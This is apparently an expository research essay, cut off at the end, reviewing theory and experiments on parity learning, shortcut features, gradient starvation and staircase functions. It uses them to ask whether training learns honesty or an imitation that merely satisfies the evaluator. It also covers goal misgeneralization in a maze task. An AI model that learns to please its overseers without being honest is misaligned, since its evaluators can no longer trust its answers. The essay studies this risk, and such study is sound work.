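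In most runs the error stayed at chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. Two findings suggest that SGD was not searching at random for the right bits during that time. Random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million runs finished close to the start. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network received.

Barak and colleagues explain the progress with a single artificial neuron that adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Every weight starts at 1, and the loss falls as the output agrees more with the label. The slope for weight $i$ is, up to sign, the average of $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$ over all inputs, counted as zero where the sum isn't positive. Multiplying by $x_i$ cancels bit $i$ if it is in the hidden set, leaving a product of $k-1$ bits, and otherwise gives a product of $k+1$ bits.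 Whether the sum is positive is decided by a majority vote of the bits, which correlates better with short products than with long ones.

When an even number $k$ of the $n$ bits are hidden, the slope for a hidden bit is $(n-k)/(k-1)$ times as large as the slope for any other bit. With four hidden bits among 101, the formulas give a slope of about 0.0004 for each hidden bit and 0.000012 for every other bit, a ratio of about 32, but measuring a slope of 0.0004 reliably takes several million examples. Over many small steps, SGD can amplify this difference long before it affects accuracy. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values and saw progress while the error was still flat.

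A developer who sees no improvement on a hard class of questions therefore can't conclude that training has stopped moving towards the right rule. But the experiments also give no reason to expect success with many hidden bits, where the plateau could last longer than any training run the developer could afford.

### When parity stops being hard

The theorem is about the average over a large class of possible rules. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) addresses the worst case. It points out that any class of networks that can express parities includes some targets that gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps, but most targets might still be easy. So the fact that a language model could in principle represent a parity is no evidence that honesty is hard for it to learn.

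For a particular hidden set, the result depends on the starting weights. A developer who knew the set could start with weights that already compute the parity. With ordinary random weights, however, failure on average across hidden sets implies failure on a typical individual set, as Abbe and Sandon explain, because shuffling the input bits turns any set of $k$ bits into any other without changing the distribution of the weights.

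This symmetry argument requires many sets of the same size. There is only one way to choose all hundred bits out of a hundred, so the bound for the *full parity* is $G^2/1$, which rules out nothing. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether a network learns the full parity depends on the distribution of its starting weights. If each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, a two-layer network learns it in a number of steps polynomial in $n$ (at most some fixed power of $n$). If the weights are drawn from a bell curve instead, the network is still no better than chance after polynomially many steps, at least under the proof's assumptions about the loss function and slightly noisy gradient descent.

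A small case shows why the ±1 weights help. With four inputs and all weights equal to +1, the weighted sum is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on how many bits are −1, and the corresponding parities are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. Changing some weights to −1 either leaves this pattern unchanged or reverses every sign in it. Each neuron's weighted sum therefore determines the parity, and the output layer only has to combine several such neurons correctly. With weights drawn from a bell curve, the sums no longer fall on five distinct values, so the parity is harder to read from them.

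The full parity has the highest possible degree, so high degree alone doesn't make a function unlearnable. Having only a few candidate functions doesn't guarantee learnability either. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that training a network with one hidden layer can fail on a single fixed parity, including the full one, and notes that the statistical-query argument cannot explain this. An optimist therefore can't answer the pessimistic view just by saying that honesty is a single rule.

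Parity also becomes much easier to learn when training supplies intermediate answers. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) break a parity of $k$ bits into a tree of two-bit products. For eight hidden bits, the model multiplies the bits in pairs to get four products, multiplies those in pairs to get two, and then multiplies the last two. The training data contain the correct result of every step, and the model receives the correct earlier results while it learns each step, a technique called teacher forcing. Kim and Suzuki prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can then learn the whole parity in a single gradient update.

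The number of candidates explains the difference. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 32 bits from 64. In the tree, the model only has to find the right pair of inputs at each step. There are 2,016 possible pairs at the first step and 4,371 at the last, when all the earlier results are also available as inputs.

In Kim and Suzuki's experiment with 32 hidden bits among 64, a model trained only on final answers learned nothing, and its loss stayed at 0.5, the value for a model that always outputs 0. A model trained to produce the intermediate values, but without teacher forcing, improved on some of them but never got the final answer right, because early errors made the later steps wrong. Training succeeded with teacher forcing, and also with a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked.

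*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with several layers can gradually absorb the intermediate steps into its internal computation, so the finished model need not write them out. This takes $\log_2 k$ training stages (five for $k = 32$ hidden bits). But whoever writes the intermediate answers for training has to know which bits matter. For honesty, developers would need to know how to get a truthful answer from the model's own concepts, which is close to the knowledge they lack.

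Choosing good training inputs requires less knowledge. Cornacchia and Mossel start training on strings in which almost every bit is +1. If 39 bits in 40 are +1, usually at most a few of the hidden bits are −1, and flipping any hidden bit flips the label. With 20 hidden bits, each has a covariance of about 0.037 with the label, and the other bits have none. The network can therefore find the hidden bits one at a time before training moves on to uniformly random strings.

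In their experiment, a small two-layer network learned a parity of 20 bits out of 100 with this curriculum and failed without it. They also prove that, for an even number of hidden bits, the computation required is polynomial in $n$, with an exponent that doesn't grow with $k$. The second phase is necessary, because networks trained only on the biased strings fit them perfectly but still made substantial errors on ordinary ones. Sometimes changing the order of the strings is enough, since Abbe and colleagues prove a gap in training steps between two networks that draw on the same distribution of strings.

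Cornacchia and Mossel also construct functions for which such a curriculum fails. The label follows one parity when few bits are +1 and an unrelated parity when many are, so the network learns nothing about one kind of string by training on the other. Developers who plan to start honesty training with easy questions face the same risk if honest answers to hard questions require a different rule.

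### The analogy with honesty

To apply these results to alignment, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about situations described by a hundred uniformly random bits, and the honest answer is the product of ten of them. One more input, $e$, is the evaluator's first impression, which matches the honest answer in 95% of the training examples. In the other 5%, investigators have corrected the evaluator, so the labels are always honest. Answering $e$ has degree 1 and is right 95% of the time, while answering honestly has degree 10 and is always right.

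The 5% are distinguishing cases that favour honesty. The model would learn to answer $e$ almost at once, because $e$ alone predicts the labels well. Networks in general lean towards low-degree solutions, according to *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023). To improve further, the model would have to learn which ten bits matter. If the network's outputs stay bounded, the calculation for ordinary parity still applies, up to a constant factor. The part of the gradient that depends on the choice of those bits is still of the order of $G/4{,}000{,}000$, so the model could stay at 95% for as long as it is practical to train it.

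This gives the pessimist something that arguments from equal scores do not. Parity shows that training may miss the better rule even after developers have collected cases that favour it. But the example depends on several assumptions:

1. The honest answer has to depend on many features jointly, so that a model that uses nine of the ten correctly does no better than chance. The features that count are the ones the network can already compute, which may be far more useful than raw text.
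2. The features have to be close to independent and evenly balanced. Cornacchia and Mossel's biased strings show how much an uneven distribution can give away, and real questions are seldom evenly distributed.
3. The honest rule has to be one of a huge number of nearly uncorrelated candidates, and the starting weights must not favour it. A pretrained model may well start with such a preference.
4. Training has to reward only final answers, with no useful intermediate answers and no helpful order of examples.
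5. Updates have to come from averages with limited precision. This is the least controversial assumption, since the exceptions that Abbe and Sandon construct look nothing like ordinary training.
6. The policy that training finds first has to have a low degree in the features available to the network.

The last assumption is harder to satisfy than the example suggests. Answering $e$ has degree 1 there only because $e$ is one of the inputs, whereas a real network has to work out what the evaluator would believe. Suppose we remove $e$ and train the network to predict it from the hundred bits. Since $e$ matches the honest answer 95% of the time, its correlation with the product of the ten hidden bits is 0.9, so the best prediction of $e$ contains that product and has degree at least 10. More generally, on uniformly random bits, any function that matches a parity more than half the time must contain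 the parity's full product as a term. Accurately imitating a well-informed person would then be about as hard to learn as honesty.

The pessimist can reply that real inputs are uneven enough for cruder cues, such as whether an answer sounds confident, to predict the evaluator. But the theorem assumes even inputs, so it would not apply, and the same unevenness might help training find the honest rule. A better reply is Christiano's point that training can reuse machinery the network already has. If the network already predicts people, $e$ really is available as a single feature. The analogy then holds only if the truth is not also a single feature, even though people's beliefs are often true and the network may have had to work out the facts to predict them.

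## What happens when a network can learn a shortcut or the intended rule

Parity theorems concern a single target, so they don't show how learning an easier rule affects how fast a network learns a harder one. Researchers have studied this with small networks and artificial data. They distinguish the *core feature*, which determines the label, from a *shortcut feature*, which is usually simpler and agrees with the label on most or all training examples. The core feature represents the intended policy, and the shortcut represents the imitation that merely passes oversight.

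### Two rules in one data set

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a data set in which they could set the difficulty of each rule separately. Every input is a string of bits in three blocks. The core feature, a function of the first block, determines the label. The shortcut is a simpler function of the second block, and the third block is noise. With probability $\lambda$ they draw a string on which the two functions agree, and otherwise they draw one on which the functions disagree. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the shortcut carries no information about the label, and at $\lambda = 1$ the two functions agree on every example. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the functions disagree on one example in ten, and the label always matches the core feature.

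In one set of experiments, the shortcut was a parity of four bits and the core feature was a parity of ten. In another, both were staircase functions, which a network can learn one term at a time, with seven bits for the shortcut and fourteen for the core feature. Qiu and colleagues rounded the staircase sums to +1 or −1 so that they could serve as labels. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. It received new strings at every step, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

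A network that uses only the shortcut gets 90% of the training examples right at $\lambda = 0.9$, so ordinary accuracy doesn't show what it has learned. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested it on strings where the two rules agree only half the time, and measured how strongly its answers correlated with each rule. A correlation of 1 means that the answers always match the rule, and 0 means that they match no more often than chance. They also froze the hidden layer, retrained the output layer on balanced data to predict one of the rules, and measured how strongly the new answers correlated with that rule. This *decoded correlation* shows whether the hidden layer computes the rule, even if the original network's answers don't depend on it.

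### How the shortcut delays the core feature

With parities, the network's answers first matched the four-bit shortcut, and the ten-bit core feature emerged later. The gradient at the start of training explains the order. For suitably initialised neurons, the gradient favours a shortcut bit or a core bit over a noise bit by

$$\text{shortcut: } (\lambda - \tfrac12)\,|\xi_{s-1} - \xi_{s+1}| \qquad \text{core: } \tfrac12\,|\xi_{c-1} - \xi_{c+1}|$$

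Here $s$ and $c$ are the numbers of bits in the two parities, and $\xi_k$ is the coefficient of a product of $k$ bits when the majority vote is written as a sum of products. These coefficients shrink quickly as $k$ grows. For strings of 101 bits and $\lambda = 0.9$, the formulas give the shortcut an advantage more than 6,000 times as large as the core feature's. If both parities had the same number of bits, the core feature would have the larger gradient at any $\lambda$ below 1.

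Qiu and colleagues then measured how long the network took to reach a core correlation of 0.95, with 30 runs for each setting. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, and even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning noticeably. Raising $\lambda$ made little difference up to a threshold, after which the training time rose steeply. On these small problems, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly even at $\lambda = 0.99$, when only one case in a hundred distinguished the core feature from the shortcut, provided that training continued and fresh data kept arriving. When the data set was limited, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse overall performance.

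### Gradient starvation

The delay comes partly from the way networks learn from their errors. Under cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. An untrained network gives each label a probability of one half, so every example pulls with strength ½. Once the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, it trusts the shortcut with probability $\lambda$. Examples where the rules agree then pull with strength only $1-\lambda$, while distinguishing cases pull with strength $\lambda$. Averaged over the data, the pull is

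$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

which is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times the original ½. Qiu and colleagues prove that the gradient for the core feature shrinks by the same factor, assuming that one part of the network has learned the shortcut perfectly and the rest still outputs almost nothing.

At $\lambda = 0.9$ the factor is 0.36. The distinguishing cases make up 10% of the examples but supply half of the remaining pull, so the rest of the network learns as if from balanced data, with a weaker signal.

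The random error in the gradient also shrinks, but only by about the square root of that factor. The network therefore needs roughly $1/(4\lambda(1-\lambda))$ times as many examples to detect the core feature as it would without the shortcut. That is about 3 times as many at $\lambda = 0.9$, 25 times at 0.99 and 250 times at 0.999. When distinguishing cases are already rare and become ten times rarer, the network needs about ten times as much data but about the same number of distinguishing cases.

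On this estimate, starvation multiplies the number of examples needed to learn the core feature. A rule that takes a thousand examples to learn alone would take about 25,000 at $\lambda = 0.99$, which is still feasible. A parity that needs trillions of examples is impractical to learn with or without a shortcut. However, the estimate covers only the start of core learning and doesn't predict the threshold that Qiu and colleagues observed. They suggest that the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above some value of $\lambda$, and that the shortcut is also harder for gradient descent to unlearn at high $\lambda$.

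The term *gradient starvation* comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses a network whose inputs contain a common feature and a rarer one. Once the network detects the common feature, it has little error left from which to learn the rarer one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the case where every feature predicts the label perfectly, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. The networks' performance dropped to chance when the simplest feature was scrambled, but stayed perfect when all the complex features were. This held for several architectures, on synthetic and image data. Much of this work relied on artificial image sets, where it is easy to say what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, set out to define the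 bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) introduces the problem through the example of Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for apparently doing arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, but he was responding to unconscious signals from his trainer. He had learned to read his evaluator, so his case resembles the alignment problem more closely than most image data sets do.

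In their own example, a network with 500 hidden neurons separates two curved groups of points in a plane. If the groups overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network uses both coordinates and draws a curved boundary. If the experimenters shift the points so that a straight line can just separate the groups, the network mostly ignores the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

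Pezeshki and colleagues also prove a version of the effect for very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their weights. If two features interact in training, making the stronger one even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The theorem describes the solution that minimises the training loss, including a penalty on large weights, so the effect is not only about how fast each feature is learned. To counter it, they penalise large outputs instead of large weights. The network then cannot become very confident from the shortcut alone, and enough error remains for it to learn other features.

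Starvation can also help when the easier feature is the one that remains valid after training, because starving the other features keeps the network from learning accidental patterns. If honesty were easier to learn than imitation, starvation would delay imitation instead of honesty.

### Staircases, and shortcuts that remain

A network trained on parities goes through a stage in which it has learned the shortcut but almost nothing of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found no such clear separation with staircases. The network learned the lower terms of both functions before the higher ones, so it made progress on the core feature while still learning the shortcut. Training can therefore reach a mixture of the two rules before it reaches either in full.

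This is a problem for methods that look for distinguishing cases by assuming that the network learns the shortcut first. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a first model briefly, treats its mistakes as likely distinguishing cases and gives them more weight in a second run. It found many of the right examples with parities, but with staircases the overlap between the examples it picked and the real distinguishing cases stayed below 0.5 (1 is perfect), and accuracy on the hardest group did not improve. A developer who studies an early version of a model to try to find dishonest answers could face the same problem.

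In both experiments the hidden neurons divided into two groups, one mostly sensitive to the shortcut's bits and the other to the core bits. When $\lambda$ was high, the shortcut group kept its weights even after the network had learned the core feature. When $\lambda$ was around 0.6, those weights faded as training went on.

A simple calculation shows why the shortcut stays. Suppose the network's output is $\gamma_c f_c + \gamma_s f_s$, where $f_c$ and $f_s$ are the values of the two rules (each +1 or −1) and the $\gamma$s are the weights it puts on them. The loss is

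$$-\lambda \log \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log \phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s), \qquad \phi(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The network answers distinguishing cases correctly if $\gamma_c$ is larger than $\gamma_s$. Before it learns the core feature, the best $\gamma_s$ is $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, or about 2.2 at $\lambda = 0.9$. Qiu and colleagues write that the best $\gamma_s$ falls to zero as $\gamma_c$ grows without bound, but minimising the loss gives a limit of $\tfrac12\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, or about 1.1. The shortcut keeps half its original weight because it still makes the network more confident on nine examples in ten. This makes their finding that shortcuts persist less surprising than their argument suggests.

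Whether a network keeps a shortcut may depend on how it is trained. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes networks trained on coloured digits, where colour is the shortcut. At a high learning rate (step size), neurons that responded mainly to colour often stopped doing so. Large updates reset them, and distinguishing cases presumably triggered those updates. The learning rate was 0.1, compared with 0.0001 in Qiu and colleagues' bit-string experiment, but the tasks and networks also differed.

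Developers can reduce a network's reliance on the shortcut without retraining the whole network. Qiu and colleagues froze the hidden layer and refitted the output layer on balanced data, in which half the examples are distinguishing cases. This lowered the output weights of the shortcut neurons relative to those of the core neurons, and accuracy on distinguishing cases rose. The gain was largest early in training, when the hidden layer had begun to compute the core feature but the answers still followed the shortcut. A small amount of balanced data was enough for most of the gain. To apply this method to honesty, a developer would need a small set of questions with known correct answers on which truth and imitation differ.

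### A theorem about a simple shortcut

Qiu and colleagues analyse separate moments of training and join them with assumptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a network from its random starting weights through a whole period of training. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is a two-bit parity up to sign, and the shortcut is a single third bit. The remaining bits of the $d$-bit string are noise. Let $\delta$ be the share of examples on which the shortcut disagrees with the label, so that $\delta = 1-\lambda$ in the notation used so far. (LaBonte and Muthukumar write $\lambda$ for this share, the reverse of Qiu and colleagues.)

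Training has three phases in their analysis:

1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden neuron's weight on the shortcut bit comes to have the same sign as its output weight. From then on, every neuron pushes the answer towards the shortcut.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially, since each step adds an amount proportional to their current size. The XOR weights also grow, but they receive a boost smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ and fall far behind. By the end of this phase, the network answers with the shortcut on almost every input.
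3. In the last and longest phase, the network is already confident on examples where the rules agree, so the shortcut grows more slowly. The same confidence starves the XOR weights, whose growth rate falls exponentially as the confidence rises.

The main theorem covers what LaBonte and Muthukumar call maximally strong correlation, meaning that $\delta$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the strings get longer. Suppose the network's size, starting weights, batch size and learning rate are also chosen suitably, and it trains on roughly as many examples as a similar network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. Its accuracy then tends to 100% where the rules agree and to 0% where they disagree. An amount of data that is enough to learn the intended rule alone can therefore be too little when a shortcut is available.

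The condition allows $\delta$ to fall quite slowly, so the training set can still contain many distinguishing cases. But the theorem describes the network at a particular stage and doesn't rule out it learning XOR later. It also gives no cut-off for strings of a given length, because it describes only the trend as $d$ grows.

The outcome appears to differ when $\delta$ is constant. In the last phase, the change in a shortcut weight $w$ at each step is approximately proportional to

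$$w\,\big(1 - \delta - \phi(\bar\gamma)\big)$$

where $\bar\gamma$ measures how strongly the network relies on the shortcut and $\phi(\bar\gamma)$ is the resulting confidence. Growth stops when the confidence reaches $1-\delta$, the rate at which the shortcut is right. This is the same stopping point that Qiu and colleagues derive for the best predictor based only on the shortcut. With a constant $\delta$, some error remains there and the XOR weights can keep growing. If $\delta$ shrinks fast enough, the shortcut is still growing when the period covered by the theorem ends.

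LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with simulations on strings of 100 bits. In a run with $\delta = 0.1$, the shortcut went through the predicted phases and suppressed XOR. With a large enough $\delta$, several neurons learned XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both kinds of example perfectly. The neurons again split into two groups, and the shortcut did not disappear.

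They also solve an idealised model with one neuron, in which XOR always overtakes the shortcut in the end if $\delta$ is constant. If the XOR weight starts at $w_0$ when the shortcut has stopped growing, the overtaking time is

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\delta(1-\delta)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

The table compares this time for $w_0 = 0.001$ with the starvation factor from Qiu and colleagues. Dividing the time by the learning rate gives the number of steps.

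| Share of distinguishing cases | Core gradient left after learning the shortcut | Time for XOR to overtake the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 18 |
| 1% | 4% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 571 |

Both calculations imply that the delay in learning the intended rule grows as cases that distinguish it from the shortcut become rarer, but stays finite as long as some exist. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for constant $\delta$ preliminary, and there is still no proof for the whole network. Their results also cover only two-layer networks trained on binary data with a single shortcut. The eventual recovery of XOR is weak evidence that networks would recover harder core features, because an XOR of two bits is far easier to learn than a parity of ten.

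### How many distinguishing cases are enough

Reinforcement learning offers a more practical test, because the network has to discover good behaviour itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earned as much reward as "go to the cheese". In the rest, the cheese was elsewhere and the mouse earned a reward only by reaching it. Of two further tasks, one had a dish that usually held the cheese, and the other had keys that the mouse used up opening chests.

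With ordinary training, about 10% of the mazes in the corner and key tasks had to be distinguishing mazes before the mouse reliably pursued the intended goal. The dish task needed about 1%. Below those levels, the mouse remained competent but pursued the wrong goal, and much longer training on the dish task helped only slightly. Langosco and colleagues had earlier succeeded at 2% with a different game, but they did not test lower rates. The required rate evidently depends on the task, and a rate that would be enough with unlimited training may fail with a realistic amount of training.

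Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that rare cases may have no effect. If the total reward in each maze is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing mazes, then a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal has an average loss of at most $\alpha$, because it loses at most 1 in each distinguishing maze and nothing in the others. If training stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score, it may stop at this one when $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

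When cases that distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule are rare, a developer can compensate by training on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that select mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best achievable score, a shortfall known as *regret*. In the corner task, all of these methods worked when 1% of mazes in the underlying data were distinguishing mazes. The most powerful version, which calculated the best score exactly and made altered copies of useful mazes, was robust in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was a distinguishing maze.

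The methods were less reliable when the algorithm had to estimate the best score from the mouse's own past attempts. In the key task, the mouse rarely did well by chance in mazes that distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule, so the algorithm underestimated the best possible score in those mazes. The more flexible selection method then did worse than ordinary training. Similarly, an evaluator who has never seen a better answer may not notice that the model's answer falls short.

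### From shortcuts to oversight

All these experiments give correct labels or rewards to the cases where the shortcut and the intended rule differ, which is the hard part under human oversight. Suppose honest answers and an imitation's answers differ on 1,000 of 10,000 training questions. If the evaluator favours the honest answer on 700 of them and the imitation's on the other 300, honesty scores better, so further training tends to favour it. If the numbers are reversed, further training reinforces the imitation.

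The important measure is therefore how often training includes cases where the policies differ *and* the evaluator scores the difference correctly. The evaluator's overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because an evaluator could be right on 99% of questions and still be wrong on nearly every question where honesty and imitation lead to different answers.

The analogy also leaves out ways in which real training could be harder or easier. The shortcut in these experiments is fixed, so any case that distinguishes it from the intended rule will always count against it. In real training, an imitation can improve, for instance by predicting the investigators who correct the evaluator, and the developer would then need new cases to distinguish it from honesty.

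Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers adds another obstacle, because training can reward the honest answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Supervised training provides the right label for a distinguishing case whether or not the network would have produced it. Under GRPO, if all the sampled answers to a distinguishing question come from the imitation and get the same low score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

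In the bit-string experiments, the shortcut and the intended rule depend on separate inputs, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real features may overlap. If predicting people's answers requires working out the facts, a model that learns to imitate those answers could learn part of what it needs to answer honestly. In the experiments, by contrast, learning the shortcut doesn't help the network compute the intended rule. The networks also start from random weights, unlike a pretrained language model.

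## The reply that intended behaviour can be learned in steps

Parity is hard to learn because a learner gains nothing until it has the whole rule. Many other rules can be learned through partial progress that improves the score, and the hierarchical reply to the pessimist is that honesty is one of them. *The subset parity learning problem*, a post for AI safety researchers, attributes the hardness of parity to a "lack of incremental pathways". It infers that a learnable algorithm has to consist of simpler pieces, each of which lowers the error and can be found by training without extraordinary luck. On this view, honest behaviour could be learned even if it is very complicated as a whole, provided that training can assemble it piece by piece and every piece improves the score when it is added.

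### How one term helps with the next

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced functions that make this idea precise. The basic staircase of degree $k$ is

$$S_k(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_k$$

More generally, a function has the staircase property if every product of two or more inputs in it contains another of its products with exactly one input fewer. (The numbers in front of the products must also be neither tiny nor huge.)

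A five-layer network trained on the staircase $S_{10}$, a function of 30 random bits, learned it almost perfectly. When the same network was trained on only the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$, it never got meaningfully below its starting error. That product is the last term of the staircase, so the network could learn it as part of a longer formula but not alone. It learned the staircase's terms in order, from shortest to longest.

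A single artificial neuron is enough to see why. Suppose it adds a constant $w_0$ to its weighted inputs and squares the sum, so that its output is $(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)^2$. The target's contribution to the pull on a weight is the average, over all inputs, of the target times the slope of the output in that weight. If the target is $x_1 + x_1x_2$, its first term pulls on $w_1$ with strength

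$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_1 \cdot 2(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)\,x_1\big] = 2w_0$$

because $x_1^2 = 1$ and each single bit averages to zero. The same calculation for the second term gives a pull on $w_2$ of $2w_1$. With 100 inputs, a typical starting weight is about 0.1, so the pull on $w_2$ starts at about 0.2. The pull on $w_1$ doesn't have to wait for any other input weight to grow. Once $w_1$ has reached 1, the pull on $w_2$ is 2, ten times as strong as before. Learning $x_1$ has created a gradient towards $x_1x_2$.

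Expanding the square gives $2w_1w_2\,x_1x_2$ among other terms, so the neuron now computes the product. A neuron in the next layer can take this product as input when it learns $x_1x_2x_3$. The network in the 2021 theorem consists of squaring neurons like this one and builds longer products from shorter ones, layer by layer.

A lone product doesn't provide such a start. If the target is just $x_1x_2$, the pull on each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are small. For a product of $k$ bits, and a neuron with a suitably curved response, the pull on each relevant weight is roughly proportional to the product of the other $k-1$ weights. With ten bits and weights of 0.1, that product is $0.1^9$, or one billionth. It takes about $1/s^2$ examples to distinguish a signal of size $s$ from random noise, so this one would take about $10^{18}$ examples.

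### Counting steps with the leap

The original definition is stricter than it needs to be. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, require only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one input not found in earlier terms. The function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4$ qualifies, and so does $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$, whose last term adds no new input. But $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ fails, because the learner has to discover $x_3$ and $x_4$ together.

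The *leap* measures how badly a function fails. Put the terms in some order, count the new inputs in each, and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest value that any order can achieve. For $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ the counts are 1, 2 and 4, and no other order does better, so the leap is 4. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture that an ordinary network trained on a fresh example at each step needs about

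$$d^{\,\max(\text{Leap}-1,\;1)}$$

steps, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. For 100 inputs it gives the following.

| Function | Leap | Order of the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ | 1 | $d$ = 100 |
| $x_1\cdots x_5 + x_1\cdots x_{10}$ | 5 | $d^4 = 10^8$ |
| $x_1\cdots x_{10}$ | 10 | $d^9 = 10^{18}$ |

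All three functions have degree 10. At a million steps a second, $10^{18}$ steps would take more than 30,000 years. A single intermediate term cuts the number of steps by a factor of ten billion.

These entries are rates of growth that omit constants, which can be enormous. For ten hidden bits among a hundred, counting candidate sets gave an estimate of about 17 trillion examples, nearly 60,000 times smaller than $10^{18}$. The theory also treats the number of relevant inputs as fixed while $d$ grows, which is a questionable assumption when ten inputs in a hundred matter. The entries are therefore not forecasts, though the gap between the first row and the last is large enough to remain after such corrections.

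The 2023 paper includes an experiment with larger leaps. The target was the sum of $x_1$ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits out of 100, so the learner had to find one input, then four more, then another four, then five. The error fell in four drops separated by long plateaus, which lasted roughly as long as the formula predicts for each leap, about $d^3$ steps for four new inputs and $d^4$ for five.

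Leap can set the order of learning even in a tiny problem. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a target that is the sum of two simple neurons. The direction halfway between the neurons has leap 1, so the learner finds it first. The direction that separates them has leap 2 and a weaker signal, and the learner finds it later.

### What the theorems cover

Different results support the top and bottom rows of the table. For the staircase, the 2022 paper proves that an amount of data proportional to $d$ is enough, given uniformly random bits and a very wide two-layer network in which each neuron contributes only a little to the output. In the same setting, it shows that this amount is too little for any function that lacks the merged-staircase property, including the lone product, and enough for almost all functions that have it. Certain symmetric functions are exceptions, but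 choosing the coefficients at random avoids them with probability 1.

The figure of $d^9$ comes from a conjecture in the 2023 paper, which proves it only when the inputs are drawn from a bell curve instead of being bits, training adjusts the first layer and then the second, and the weights are limited in how large they can grow. For several terms, the proof covers nested products in which each term adds a leap of at least two. For bits, Abbe and colleagues prove a related lower bound: any method that works from noisy correlations with the label needs an amount of computation that grows at least like $d^{\text{Leap}}$. That bound doesn't cover ordinary SGD on single examples, so the claim that SGD needs $d^9$ steps to learn a lone product of ten bits remains a well-supported conjecture.

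The theorem about the original staircase property covers deeper networks, but it assumes that the connections are sparse and random and that the neurons are trained one at a time. Only the experiments used standard networks and standard SGD.

The leap formula also assumes that training uses fresh examples at each step, but developers often reuse data. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) analyses two-layer networks that take two gradient steps on each example. These networks start to find the relevant directions of almost any function in about $d \log d$ steps, even where the leap formula predicts many more. The second step in effect lets training work with a transformed label, such as the label's square. Sparse parities are among the exceptions because their labels are always +1 or −1. Any transformation of such a label $y$ has the form $a + by$, which adds no information.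 Reusing data may therefore help less when an evaluator only passes or fails an answer than when it gives graded scores.

The optimist's argument also has a limit, because the leap measures only how many inputs the learner must discover at once. A function such as $x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_P$ plus a product of half of those inputs has leap 1, since the single terms reveal which inputs matter. The network must still compute the long product, and Abbe and colleagues warn that this may be hard when $P$ is large. Similarly, a developer could reward a model for attending to every relevant consideration without teaching it to combine them.

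### Where real data might supply the steps

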